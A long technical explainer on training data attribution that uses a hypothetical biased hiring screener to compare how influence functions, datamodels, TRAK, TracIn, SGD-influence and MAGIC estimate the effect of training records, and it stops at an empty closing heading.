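# Can training data attribution reliably trace a model's biased behaviour to its causes?

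## What does it mean to say that training data caused a biased outcome?

Training data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would change if its training data changed. Researchers use it to find mislabelled examples, trace odd answers to the documents behind them, and look for the origin of unequal treatment, such as a hiring tool passing over women. Unequal outcomes like this also lead to lawsuits, where a claimant has to prove causation. Researchers and courts both speak of causes, but they usually compare different things.

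A hypothetical employer has records of 10,000 past hiring decisions, 2,000 of them from one old office. It uses the records to train a screener, a model that takes a job application and outputs yes or no for the next round. The employer then runs the screener on new applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The screener selects 300 men and 180 women.

### How past decisions become a model

The 10,000 records are the training set. Each pairs an application with a label, which here is the recruiter's decision. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple screener might have one parameter for each item on the application form, while a large language model has billions. Training adjusts the parameters until the formula's output comes close to the recruiters' decisions.

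The loss on a record is a number that measures how far the model's prediction is from the label. For yes-or-no decisions, a common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that label. If recruiters accepted an applicant and the screener put the probability of acceptance at 0.9, the loss on that record is 0.11. If the screener had put it at 0.2, the loss would be 1.61.

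The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A typical training algorithm computes the gradient on a small batch of records, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new batches, often many thousands of times. Training is random in at least two ways, because the parameters usually start from random values and the records arrive in shuffled order. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices, and the same records can yield a different model with a different seed. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) criticise traditional attribution methods for ignoring this.

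This procedure does not distinguish sound past decisions from prejudiced ones. If past recruiters turned away capable women, each rejection counts as a correct answer in the loss, and the screener scores better by reproducing it.

### Measuring the disparity

The screener selects 30% of the men and 18% of the women. The selection-rate gap is the difference between the two rates, 12 percentage points. The selection ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60. The same ratio can occur with different gaps. An employer who selected 3% of men and 1.8% of women would also have a ratio of 0.60, but a gap of only 1.2 points.

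American regulators have mostly looked at the ratio. Under 1978 guidelines, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence of adverse impact, though a large difference may not count if it is based on small numbers. The EEOC intends to rescind the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that final action on one part of them was projected for November 2026, and Law360, in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

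Neither figure measures whether the selected applicants were qualified. *Ethical Adversaries* (2020) points out that an employer could equalise selection rates while choosing an unqualified person over a qualified one. Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) proposed comparing true positive rates instead, meaning the share of qualified applicants in each group whom the model selects. Suppose that 400 of the men and 240 of the women are qualified, and that the screener selects 240 of those men and 144 of those women. Both true positive rates are 60%, so their difference is zero, although the selection-rate gap is still 12 points. If 400 of the women were qualified and the screener still selected 144 of them, their true positive rate would be 36% and the difference would be 24 points.

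This measure requires someone to decide who counts as qualified. If the only evidence is a record of past decisions, past refusals help set that standard, and a model that copies them can look fair. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on disparate impact gives the example of women who deserved promotion but were recorded in the data as not promoted.

### Three causal questions

One question is whether using the screener caused the disparity. Answering it requires comparing the outcomes of hiring with the screener to the outcomes of whatever method the employer would otherwise have used. It does not require knowing how the screener works internally.

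Training data attribution addresses the different question of whether particular data caused the screener to behave as it does. Answering it means taking the use of a screener for granted and comparing the actual screener with one the employer might have built in the same way from different records.

The cause may instead be a training choice other than the data, such as the form of the model, the number of training steps, or the outcome the designers told it to predict. The comparison is then between models trained on the same records with different procedures. *On the Cause of Unfairness* (Yao and Liu, 2023) calls training data the major source of unfairness, but also lists model architecture and distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on.

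Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. The screener might cause the whole gap even though no one set of records is the main cause. Or the old office's records might account for a third of the gap in the screener's decisions, even though the recruiters the screener replaced would have produced a wider gap.

Under disparate impact law, a neutral practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group. This law mostly addresses the effect of using the system. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the claimant must identify a "particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact", but usually need not prove at the outset why the practice has that effect.

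### Writing the counterfactual down

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use a notation that makes the question about data exact. It has four parts.

- w is a list of weights, one for each example in a pool of possible training examples. A weight of 1 means that the example counts normally in the loss, 0 means that it is absent, and 2 means that it counts double.
- A is the training algorithm. It takes w and returns trained parameters. Every aspect of training apart from the data belongs to A, including the model's form, the size of the steps and their number.
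- φ is a measurement, which takes a trained model and returns a single number. For the employer it could be the selection-rate gap on the 2,000 new applicants.
- f(w) = φ(A(w)) is the model output function: the number one would measure after training with weights w.

Their illustration is linear regression, which predicts a quantity y from a list of features x. There the training algorithm picks the parameters θ that make the weighted squared error as small as possible,

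A(w) = argmin over θ of Σᵢ wᵢ (θᵀxᵢ − yᵢ)²,

and φ might be the squared error on one new case. Algebra then gives f(w) directly. For a neural network no such formula exists, and the sure way to learn f(w) is to train the model again with the weights w and measure the result. This is counterfactual retraining. An attribution method is an attempt to predict f(w) without paying for it.

In the hiring example, **1** is the list of weights that includes all 10,000 records, so f(**1**) = 12 points. The list w′ is the same except that the old office's 2,000 records have weight zero. The effect of those records, meaning what removing them would undo, is f(**1**) − f(w′), with the algorithm A and the measurement φ held fixed. Examining a training choice would instead mean keeping w fixed and changing A. The notation doesn't cover whether using the screener caused the disparity, because the alternative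 may be a human recruiter rather than another trained model.

The seed is also part of A. If the seed can vary, f(w) differs between training runs, and an attribution method can at best predict its average over many runs. Ilyas and Engstrom call it single-model attribution when the seed and all other random choices stay fixed.

The choice of φ needs as much care as the choice of w. A selection rate changes only when an applicant crosses the cut-off, so a tiny change in the weights will usually leave the 300 and the 180 unchanged, but another may shift a rate by a tenth of a point. Gradient-based methods cannot work with a quantity that is flat almost everywhere, so they substitute a smooth one. Yao and Liu, for instance, compare the two groups' average scores rather than the yes-or-no decisions. However, the gap between average scores can shrink without any decision changing.

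Attribution results can depend heavily on which quantity stands in for the behaviour being explained. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this from a different task, finding mislabelled images. The researchers gave wrong labels to a fifth of 45,000 small photographs, trained an image classifier on the set, and used attribution scores to look for the errors. When they used a method called TracIn and measured behaviour by the loss on trusted images, 54% of the top tenth of suspects were real errors. When they used the model's raw score for the correct class instead, the figure rose to 83%. The same change lowered the figure for another method, LiSSA, from 65% to 49%. No stand-in was best throughout, so a report that some records drove a selection-rate gap should state which quantity the method tracked.

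### What would have replaced the data?

The difference f(**1**) − f(w′) has a definite value only because w′ specifies an alternative. The claim "The old office's records caused the gap" doesn't specify one, so the difference could be almost anything until someone does.

Suppose a simplified screener learns only the rates at which past recruiters accepted men and women, and then accepts new applicants at those rates. The 10,000 records are split evenly between men and women, both in the old office and elsewhere. Recruiters in every office accepted 30% of men. The old office accepted 20 of its 1,000 women, and the other offices accepted 880 of their 4,000, for a total of 900 out of 5,000, or 18%. The screener therefore accepts 30% of men and 18% of women, which reproduces the 12-point gap.

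| What happens to the old office's 2,000 records | Women's selection rate | Gap, in points | Part of the gap put down to the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay | 18.0% | 12.0 | – |
| The employer deletes them | 22.0% | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| The employer halves their weight | 19.8% | 10.2 | 1.8 |
| Records from an office that accepted 30% of both sexes take their place | 23.6% | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Records from another office with the same habits take their place | 18.0% | 12.0 | 0.0 |

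Every line is correct, and exact apart from rounding. Depending on the line, the records account for a third of the gap, nearly half of it, or none. The notation can express all of these cases because the pool can include examples that the employer never used. Replacing a record means changing its weight from 1 to 0 and the substitute's weight from 0 to 1.

Li and colleagues found the same thing in a trained model. They chose a type of model simple enough to compute effects exactly, and ranked its training images once by the effect of removing each image and once by the effect of giving it extra weight. The two rankings differed. Both were exact, so the disagreement came from measuring different effects, not from the inaccurate methods that practitioners often blame.

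Some methods implicitly compare the training data with an alternative dataset. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) shows this for influence functions, which use gradients and curvature to estimate the effect of removing or reweighting an example. When the loss is squared error, the alternative is a dataset in which the model's own prediction replaces each label. An example that the model already fits perfectly therefore gets a score of zero, whatever it contains. Actually removing an example can mislead in a similar way. In the paper's toy case, deleting a training point right beside the test point and refitting leaves the curve unchanged, because the curve already passed through the deleted point.

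Leave-one-out effects (the change from removing one example and retraining) can miss the source of bias in hiring records, where prejudice is likely to be repetitive. If an office refused women in hundreds of similar cases, deleting any one refusal would barely change the model, so every record could appear to have almost no effect. Measuring the effect of all the office's records together avoids this problem. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on image generators, defines group attribution this way, by comparing the full model with one trained without the group.

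Deleting the office's records is still an odd alternative to consider if the complaint is that the office treated women unfairly, because it also discards everything the office got right. Yao and Liu allow for other changes, such as a different label, different features, or a record from a different group. Changing the label is easy, but changing a woman's record into a man's is harder because the rest of the application would presumably differ too. They therefore train a generative network to turn records from one group into plausible records from the other, and use the original model to label the new records. This last step is a reason for caution, because the model suspected of bias is being used to help determine what fairer data would have looked like.

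Yao and Liu say that they use "counterfactual" in its everyday sense and that their work is not causal inference. *GUDA* has a similar caveat, that its counterfactual compares two trained models. Neither counterfactual describes what would have happened if the old office had hired fairly. More women would have worked there, some would have taken that experience to other offices, and the other 8,000 records might have been different too. Retraining without the 2,000 records leaves those 8,000 unchanged.

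## How does an influence function score a training example?

Measuring the effect of every hiring record by counterfactual retraining would take 10,000 training runs. An influence function estimates all 10,000 effects from the model the employer already has. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find data points with an unusually large effect on a fitted model, often in datasets of a few dozen points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks.

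### Reweighting one record

The derivation begins with a tiny change in a record's weight and works out how fast the parameters move in response. Write n for the number of records, ℓ(z, θ) for the loss on record z when the parameters are θ, and R(θ) for the average loss over all n records. Training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimise R. Now give record z a small extra weight ε:

θ(ε) = argmin over θ of R(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ).

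Setting ε = 0 gives the existing model. Each record has weight 1/n in the average, so setting ε = −1/n removes z. The rest of the calculation takes five steps.

1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every ε, ∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
2. Differentiate this with respect to ε and set ε = 0. The result is H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R, which measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.
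3. Solve for the rate of change: dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).
4. Multiply by −1/n, because that is the value of ε that removes the record. The parameters change by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).
5. Apply the chain rule to carry this over to any smooth measurement φ. Removing z changes φ by about (1/n) ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

The last expression is the record's influence score. If φ measures the gap between two groups, a negative score means removing the record would narrow the gap. Some papers instead report the effect of increasing the record's weight, which reverses the sign.

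In logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no decisions, ∇ℓ is the applicant's features multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the label. That difference is 0.9 if the screener gave a rejected woman a 90% chance of acceptance, and 0.05 if it gave her a 5% chance, so a rejection that the screener has learned to predict has a much smaller gradient than one it did not predict. Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as a measure of how strongly the other records resist the change. ∇φ is the sensitivity of the measurement to the parameters.

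### From test loss to a gap between groups

Most papers choose the loss on a single test case as φ. The derivation needs only a measurement with a gradient, though, so a measure of group disparity D(θ) can take its place:

change in D from removing z ≈ (1/n) ∇Dᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

*Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) uses this version with the opposite sign. It defines D as the absolute difference between the two groups' average scores on a separate validation set.

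The selection-rate gap will not work as D because it changes only when an applicant crosses the cut-off. ∇D would be zero, so every training record would score zero, even if a few of them had produced the whole gap. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Wang and Liu, 2022) uses a smooth substitute for the gap, as do Yao and Liu.

An average score counts every change in an applicant's score equally, however far the applicant is from the cut-off. A closer substitute replaces the jump at the cut-off with a steep S-shaped curve, so that borderline applicants count most. A steeper curve matches real decisions better, but a gradient predicts it well over a shorter distance. Koh and Liang faced a related problem with a model whose training loss had a sharp corner. The raw calculation greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples. After they rounded the corner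 slightly, predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.91 when they made the rounding a hundred times broader.

*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how removing a record would change the total loss on each group and takes the difference, instead of differentiating the selection-rate gap. The difference in losses is not the same as that gap, because a screener can have a low loss on women simply by repeating past refusals. Removing a record could therefore change the difference in losses a lot but the selection-rate gap very little.

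### A case small enough to check by hand

The mean of a list of numbers is the value θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − x)², so calculating a mean is a very simple kind of training. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4. The gradient for a number x is 4 − x, and the curvature H is 1. The influence function therefore predicts that removing x will change the mean by (4 − x)/5.

| Numbers removed | New mean | Actual change | Estimated change |
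|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| 4 and 10 | 2.0 | −2.0 | −1.2 |

The estimate for the 10 is too small because it approximates a curve with a straight line. Adding weight ε to the 10 moves the mean by exactly 6ε/(1 + ε). The slope at ε = 0 is 6, so the straight-line estimate at ε = −0.2 is −1.2. The true change is −1.5 because the curve gets steeper as ε decreases.

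The last row has a larger error. Removing only the 4 has no effect, because it equals the mean. Once the 10 is gone, however, the mean is 2.5, and removing the 4 lowers it by another 0.5. The influence function misses this because it calculates both scores at the original mean and adds them. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, stress that the scores add up only because the approximation is first-order. The effects of actual retraining need not add up in this way.

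If one removes k of the n numbers in a mean, the estimated change equals the true change multiplied by 1 − k/n. Removing one number out of 10,000 therefore gives an error of 0.01%, and removing two out of five gives 40%.

The same rule applies to the simplified screener that learns only the rates at which recruiters accepted men and women. The women's rate is the mean of 5,000 ones and zeros, 18%. Deleting one refusal of a woman narrows the gap by an estimated 0.18/5,000, or 0.0036 percentage points, and deleting one acceptance widens it by 0.0164 points. The old office refused 980 women and accepted 20, so deleting all its records narrows the gap by an estimated 3.5 − 0.3 = 3.2 points. Its records of men cancel out because it accepted men at the same 30% rate as everyone else. Retraining without the office's records narrows the gap by 4.0 points, so the estimate is a fifth too low. Halving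 the records' weight instead narrows the gap by an estimated 1.6 points and an actual 1.8.

Every refusal of a woman gets the same score here, whichever office made it and whether or not it was justified, because the score measures only how far a record moves the rate. It doesn't indicate whether the recruiter was prejudiced.

The rule also fails in the extreme case where every relevant record is deleted. Suppose the screener learned a separate acceptance rate for graduates of one women's college, all of whom had applied to the old office. Only their records determine this rate, so k equals n. The differences between these records and their average sum to zero, so the estimated effect of deleting all the records is also zero. In fact, the screener would have no basis for judging these graduates after the deletion.

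Koh and Liang (2017) left the effect of whole subpopulations as an open question. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that estimates for groups often correlated well with the actual effects, even when the estimates were far too large or small. They also showed theoretically that this correlation need not hold.

Heo and colleagues try to correct group estimates by adding a second-order term for the curvature of the measurement φ. For a group S, the term is (1/2n²) uᵀ H_φ u, where u is the sum of H⁻¹∇ℓ over the group and H_φ is the Hessian of φ. It includes a contribution from every pair of records in the group, so it can capture overlap between near-duplicates. The term would not change the estimate in the mean example, because the measurement there is the parameter itself, which has no curvature. All of the error comes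 from the curved path of the parameter. An earlier method by Basu and co-workers corrects the path, but Heo and colleagues note that it performed worse on non-linear models.

### Which assumptions do neural networks break?

Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters has a single minimum, which training can reach. For a neural network, each of the main assumptions in the derivation is questionable.

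- **The parameters are at a minimum.** Developers usually stop training early, to save money or to keep the model from fitting noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a trained network's parameters are scarcely ever exactly at a minimum. Some of the change after retraining may then come from the additional training and not from the missing record.
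- **The loss curves upwards in every direction.** Large networks often have more parameters than training examples, so many settings fit the data equally well and the loss is flat in some directions. H then has no inverse. In other directions the loss may curve downwards, and the formula can move the parameters the wrong way.
- **The change is small.** This holds best for one record among many. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed more of the data.

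The formula covers only small movements around the existing minimum, but a network with many minima may end at a different one when retrained from new random parameters.

### Damping

The usual remedy for flat directions is damping, which replaces H⁻¹ with (H + λI)⁻¹. This adds a positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, which prevents division by zero. In the example of the mean, λ = 0.25 raises the curvature from 1 to 1.25 and shrinks the estimate for removing the 10 from −1.2 to −0.96.

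The choice of the damping λ can also change which records rank highest. For example, a model might have two directions with curvatures of 1 and 0.001, and a measurement might be equally sensitive to both. Record A has a gradient of 1 in the steep direction, and record B has a gradient of 0.05 in the flat one. Without the factor 1/n, A scores about 1.0 and B scores 25 when λ is 0.001. When λ is 0.1, A scores 0.91 and B scores 0.50. Two experts who chose different values of λ could therefore rank the same records differently, even if both calculated correctly.

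Damping is not enough if the loss has negative curvature stronger than λ. Researchers therefore often replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which is computed as if the network's outputs were linear in its parameters. For common losses, G has no negative curvature, so G + λI is always invertible.

These repairs change what the score estimates. Bae and colleagues show that it now approximates the effect of reducing one example's weight while keeping the parameters near their trained values and the predictions on the training data near their current ones. They call this the proximal Bregman response function. In *Steering by Influence* (2026), λ sets how far the parameters may move.

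Bae and colleagues also divided the difference between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Most of the difference came from starting at the trained parameters instead of fresh ones, from damping, which pulls the parameters towards their trained values, and from incomplete training. The linear approximation and errors in solving the equations contributed much less. They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one researchers usually have in mind.

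A damped score estimates how the employer's existing screener would shift if one record lost some weight and little else about the screener changed, rather than how a screener trained from scratch without that record would behave.

### Making the calculation feasible for language models

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion times a billion entries, far too many to store or invert. Part of the solution is to first calculate H⁻¹∇φ, which is a single list of numbers, and then multiply it by each record's gradient. This order suits a disparity measure well because D is a single number however many applicants it covers.

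Koh and Liang obtained that list without writing out H. One of the algorithms they used, LiSSA, starts with a rough answer and improves it repeatedly using small samples of the data. Each round takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate answer often requires thousands of rounds.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces the full matrix with a simpler one. It first ignores curvature between different layers, which leaves one block per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block still has a trillion entries. The gradient for each weight is the value of an input multiplied by the gradient at an output. K-FAC treats these two quantities as statistically independent, so it can represent the block with one 1,000-by-1,000 matrix for the inputs and another for the outputs. Together these matrices have two million entries,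 and K-FAC can invert each separately.

The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, which takes another pass over the data. Damping then only requires adding λ to each measured value.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC matched LiSSA's accuracy with much less computation, but the paper measured accuracy against the proximal Bregman response function rather than retraining. The researchers covered only one type of layer, studied models before fine-tuning (the later training that turns a language model into an assistant), and searched a fraction of the training text. They expected to have missed some sequences more influential than those they found.

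Searching the training text takes a lot of computation because every passage needs its own gradient, which has one number for each model parameter. Grosse and colleagues reduced the work per query by compressing the query gradients and scoring dozens of queries in one pass. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) presents TrackStar, a method that compresses the training gradients too, so that they can be stored once and reused for any query. TrackStar processes each gradient in four steps.

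1. It divides every entry by that entry's typical size during training, so that a few parameters with large gradients do not dominate.
2. It compresses the result to 65,536 numbers, each a random mixture of the original entries. Such mixtures roughly preserve the similarity between gradients.
3. It corrects for curvature with a matrix built from both training and query gradients, which reduces the weight of features that all the queries share, such as a common question format.
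4. It scales the result to length one.

The score is the product of the two processed gradients. Chang and colleagues applied the method to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training text, about 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. Results for this model were still improving at 65,536 numbers per gradient, the most the researchers had memory for, so the compression was losing useful detail. The third step makes a passage's score depend on which other queries the researcher included.

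*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these shortcuts on a small language model. K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked training sentences almost identically, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 when everything else stayed the same. Gradient handling made more difference. Rankings from the method that scores queries in batches correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with rankings from compressed training gradients, although this test used just 16 pairs of queries for each grammatical pattern.

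Chang and colleagues found that when gradients were not scaled to length one, long and irrelevant passages often came top because their gradients were large. Scaling has its own drawbacks, though. Sindlinger and colleagues used it and found many short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." near the top, which they attributed to the scaling. Scaling also discards the size of the effect, so two records whose processed gradients point the same way get the same score, even if one would move the model a hundred times as far. These scores can rank the old office's records, but their sum does not estimate how many points of the selection-rate gap those records account for.

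## How do datamodels and methods that follow the training run differ?

An influence function starts from a finished model and estimates how it would respond to a small change in the training data. Datamodels measure the effect of the data more directly, by training thousands of new models on different parts of it. TracIn and similar methods go back over the original training run and add up the effects of the steps that used each record.

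### Datamodels

*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) treats training as a black box and measures only the training data that goes in and the trained model's outputs.

1. Draw a random subset of the 10,000 records, for example half of them.
2. Train a screener on the subset and measure its selection-rate gap on the 2,000 new applicants.
3. Do this m times, with a new subset each time.
4. Fit a regression that predicts the gap from which records were present.

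Write wᵢⱼ = 1 if record i was in subset j and 0 if it was not, and fⱼ for the gap measured on the j-th screener. A linear datamodel chooses the numbers β₀ and βᵢ that minimise

(1/m) Σⱼ (β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢⱼ − fⱼ)² + γ Σᵢ |βᵢ|.

The coefficient βᵢ estimates the effect of record i, and a group's estimated effect is the sum of its members' coefficients. If the subsets are random halves and γ is zero, βᵢ is almost exactly the average gap of the screeners trained with record i minus the average gap of those trained without it.

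The last term is a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. It matters a great deal because there are so many coefficients to estimate. Ilyas and colleagues' datamodels predicted worse with 300,000 trained models and no penalty than with 10,000 models and a well-chosen penalty. The penalty suits a photograph whose classification depends on a few training images. It is riskier for a selection-rate gap that comes from hundreds of small effects, because it may remove many of them.

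Datamodels don't need gradients, so they can use the actual selection-rate gap instead of a smooth substitute. But each new screener has its own seed, so the coefficients describe the average over many training runs, not the employer's own screener.

The main drawback of datamodels is the amount of computation they require. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images. Each model took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, which adds up to 59 days. They also trained 1.5 million models on subsets containing a tenth of the images. However, the same models can be used to answer many questions. The employer could fit one datamodel to the gap and another to the women's selection rate without training any more models.

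### TRAK, a cheaper approximation

In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) aim for similar predictions from far fewer models. They approximate the neural network with a logistic regression, because logistic regression has a good formula for leave-one-out effects.

1. They replace the network's output with a straight-line approximation around the trained parameters. The approximate model is a logistic regression in which each record's features are the gradient of the network's output on that record.
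2. They compress each gradient into a much shorter list of random mixtures, as TrackStar does.
3. They apply a simplified version of the leave-one-out formula. The score of record i is gᵀ(GᵀG)⁻¹gᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where g is the compressed gradient of the output to be explained, gᵢ is the record's own compressed gradient, G stacks the gradients of all the training records, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the record's label.
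4. They do this for several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average the results.
5. They shrink all the scores towards zero and set the smallest to exactly zero.

Park and colleagues point out that the third step alone amounts to an influence function with the Gauss-Newton matrix. The fourth step brings TRAK closer to a datamodel. Averaging over models reduces differences caused by the random seed, and training them on different subsets is meant to help with duplicated or repetitive data. Park and colleagues report that TRAK's accuracy is comparable to datamodels' while using, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation.

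TRAK needs gradients, so it cannot use the raw selection-rate gap. The employer could instead apply it to each applicant's log-odds of acceptance (the logarithm of the probability of acceptance divided by the probability of rejection) and compare the averages for men and women.

### TracIn adds up the steps

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from what happens in a single training step. Suppose step t uses a batch of b records and a step size η. Each record z in the batch moves the parameters by −(η/b)∇ℓ(z, θₜ), so it changes a smooth measurement φ by about −(η/b)∇φ(θₜ)·∇ℓ(z, θₜ). TracIn adds up these changes over all the steps that used the record:

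TracIn(z) = −Σₜ (ηₜ/b) ∇φ(θₜ)·∇ℓ(z, θₜ).

With this sign, a positive score means that training on the record increased φ. Garima and colleagues use the opposite sign because they measure how much a record reduces the loss on a test case. In the ideal version, each step uses one record and each change in φ is measured exactly, so the scores of all the records add up to the total change in φ over training.

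Methods that follow the training run implicitly compare the trained model with the untrained model, not with a model trained on other data. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) likewise distinguishes TracIn, which holds the training set fixed and follows the model through time, from the earlier methods it covers, which define influence by changes to the training set.

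Calculating a gradient at every step takes a lot of computation, so practitioners usually apply the formula only at checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers save at intervals during training. The choice of checkpoints can affect the ranking. Garima and colleagues gave wrong labels to a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and used TracIn to look for the mislabelled images. They found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs with the checkpoint from the 30th pass through the data, and more of the mislabelled trucks with the one from the 150th. They recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because gradients late in training are tiny.

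### What happens after the step

TracIn does not account for how removing a record would change later training steps. A one-parameter example shows why this matters. The parameter θ starts at 0, and the model trains on the numbers 8, 4 and 4 in that order. Each step moves θ halfway to the current number.

| | Start | After 8 | After first 4 | After second 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three numbers | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
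| Without the 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

TracIn gives the 8 a score of 4, since θ rose by 4 when training used it, and gives the other numbers zero. But leaving out the 8 lowers the final θ only from 4 to 3, because the later steps then raise θ by 3.

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, account for the later steps. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the basic batch-by-batch training algorithm. They ask where the same run would have ended, with the same starting parameters and batches, if one record had contributed nothing. For a record that training used once, at step s of a run that ends with parameters θ_T, their estimate is

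change in parameters ≈ (ηₛ/b) (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇ℓ(z, θₛ).

Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step t, and each bracket describes how that step shrinks or enlarges an earlier difference. In the example, the step size is 0.5 and the curvature is 1, so each bracket equals 0.5. Without the 8, θ differs by −4 at first and by −4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −1 at the end, which is the correct answer. If training used a record several times, the method adds up one such term for each use.

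The calculation, known as SGD-influence, can score every record in one backward pass through the run. It starts with the gradient of φ at the end of training and multiplies it by each bracket in turn. It needs the parameters, the step size and the list of records in the batch for every step. A model with a billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, so saving the parameters at 10,000 steps would take about 40 terabytes.

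The formula also assumes plain SGD, but developers train most modern models with AdamW. AdamW sets the size and direction of each step using running averages of past gradients, so a record continues to affect updates after its batch has passed. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended the calculation to follow these averages, and the extended version agreed better with retraining in all four settings tested.

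### MAGIC differentiates the whole run

With the seed fixed, the model output function f(w) depends only on the weights of the records. Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC calculates its exact gradient, which contains one number ∂f/∂wᵢ for each record. The predicted output for any other set of weights is then

f(**1**) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1).

The calculation works backwards.

1. Run the training with every random choice fixed.
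2. Calculate how φ responds to small changes in the final training state. This state includes the parameters and anything else the algorithm keeps, such as AdamW's running averages.
3. Reload the state and the batch from the step before. Work out how the weight of each record in the batch affected that step, and through it φ.
4. Work out how φ responds to small changes in this earlier state, and go back another step.
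5. On reaching the start, add up each record's contributions.

For plain SGD, MAGIC gives the same answer as Hara and colleagues' formula, but it also covers other training algorithms and doesn't need to store every state. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced its storage scheme, REPLAY, which saves a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of the training. For a run of 1,000 steps, REPLAY could keep about 30 states at a time and do the equivalent of about four training runs.

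In practice, the full calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once, and it must be repeated for each measurement. Explaining thousands of separate predictions therefore requires thousands of calculations, but explaining a gap between two groups' average scores requires only one.

The gradient is exact, but the prediction is still a straight line, so it becomes somewhat less accurate as more data is removed. It is also useless if f(w) is too jagged. Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training routines often produce infinite or unhelpful gradients, and that developers may have to alter the routine to make f(w) smooth. If the employer did not train its screener this way, MAGIC would have to be applied to a modified version of it. A simple alternative is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores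 then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps.

### Records from the original run

These methods place very different demands on whoever kept the files.

| Method | What it needs from the original run | New training |
|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | The data and the training procedure | Often hundreds of thousands of models |
| TRAK | The data and the training procedure | Several models, or none if checkpoints from one run take their place |
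| TracIn, with checkpoints | The data, saved parameters and step sizes | None |
| SGD-influence | The data, and the batch, step size and parameters at every step | None if the records exist |
| MAGIC | The data, the starting state, the batch order and all other random choices | Three to five runs' worth of computation per measurement |

An employer who kept only the finished screener and its data could still use datamodels or TRAK, but could not reconstruct the original run. A developer who plans ahead can save information about the run without adding much training time. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) saves a compressed gradient for each example during training, along with the file the example came from. This added 2.6% to the time taken to fine-tune a language model with a billion parameters. However, the saved gradients are not enough to replay the run.

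All of these methods assume that the pool of data stays the same. That assumption fails if the employer regularly retrains the screener on the careers of people the screener selected. Removing the old office's records would then change whom the first screener accepted, and so the data for the next one. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions. The paper limits attribution to one round of training at a time and does not try to trace the effect through later rounds.

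### Two sources with the same bias

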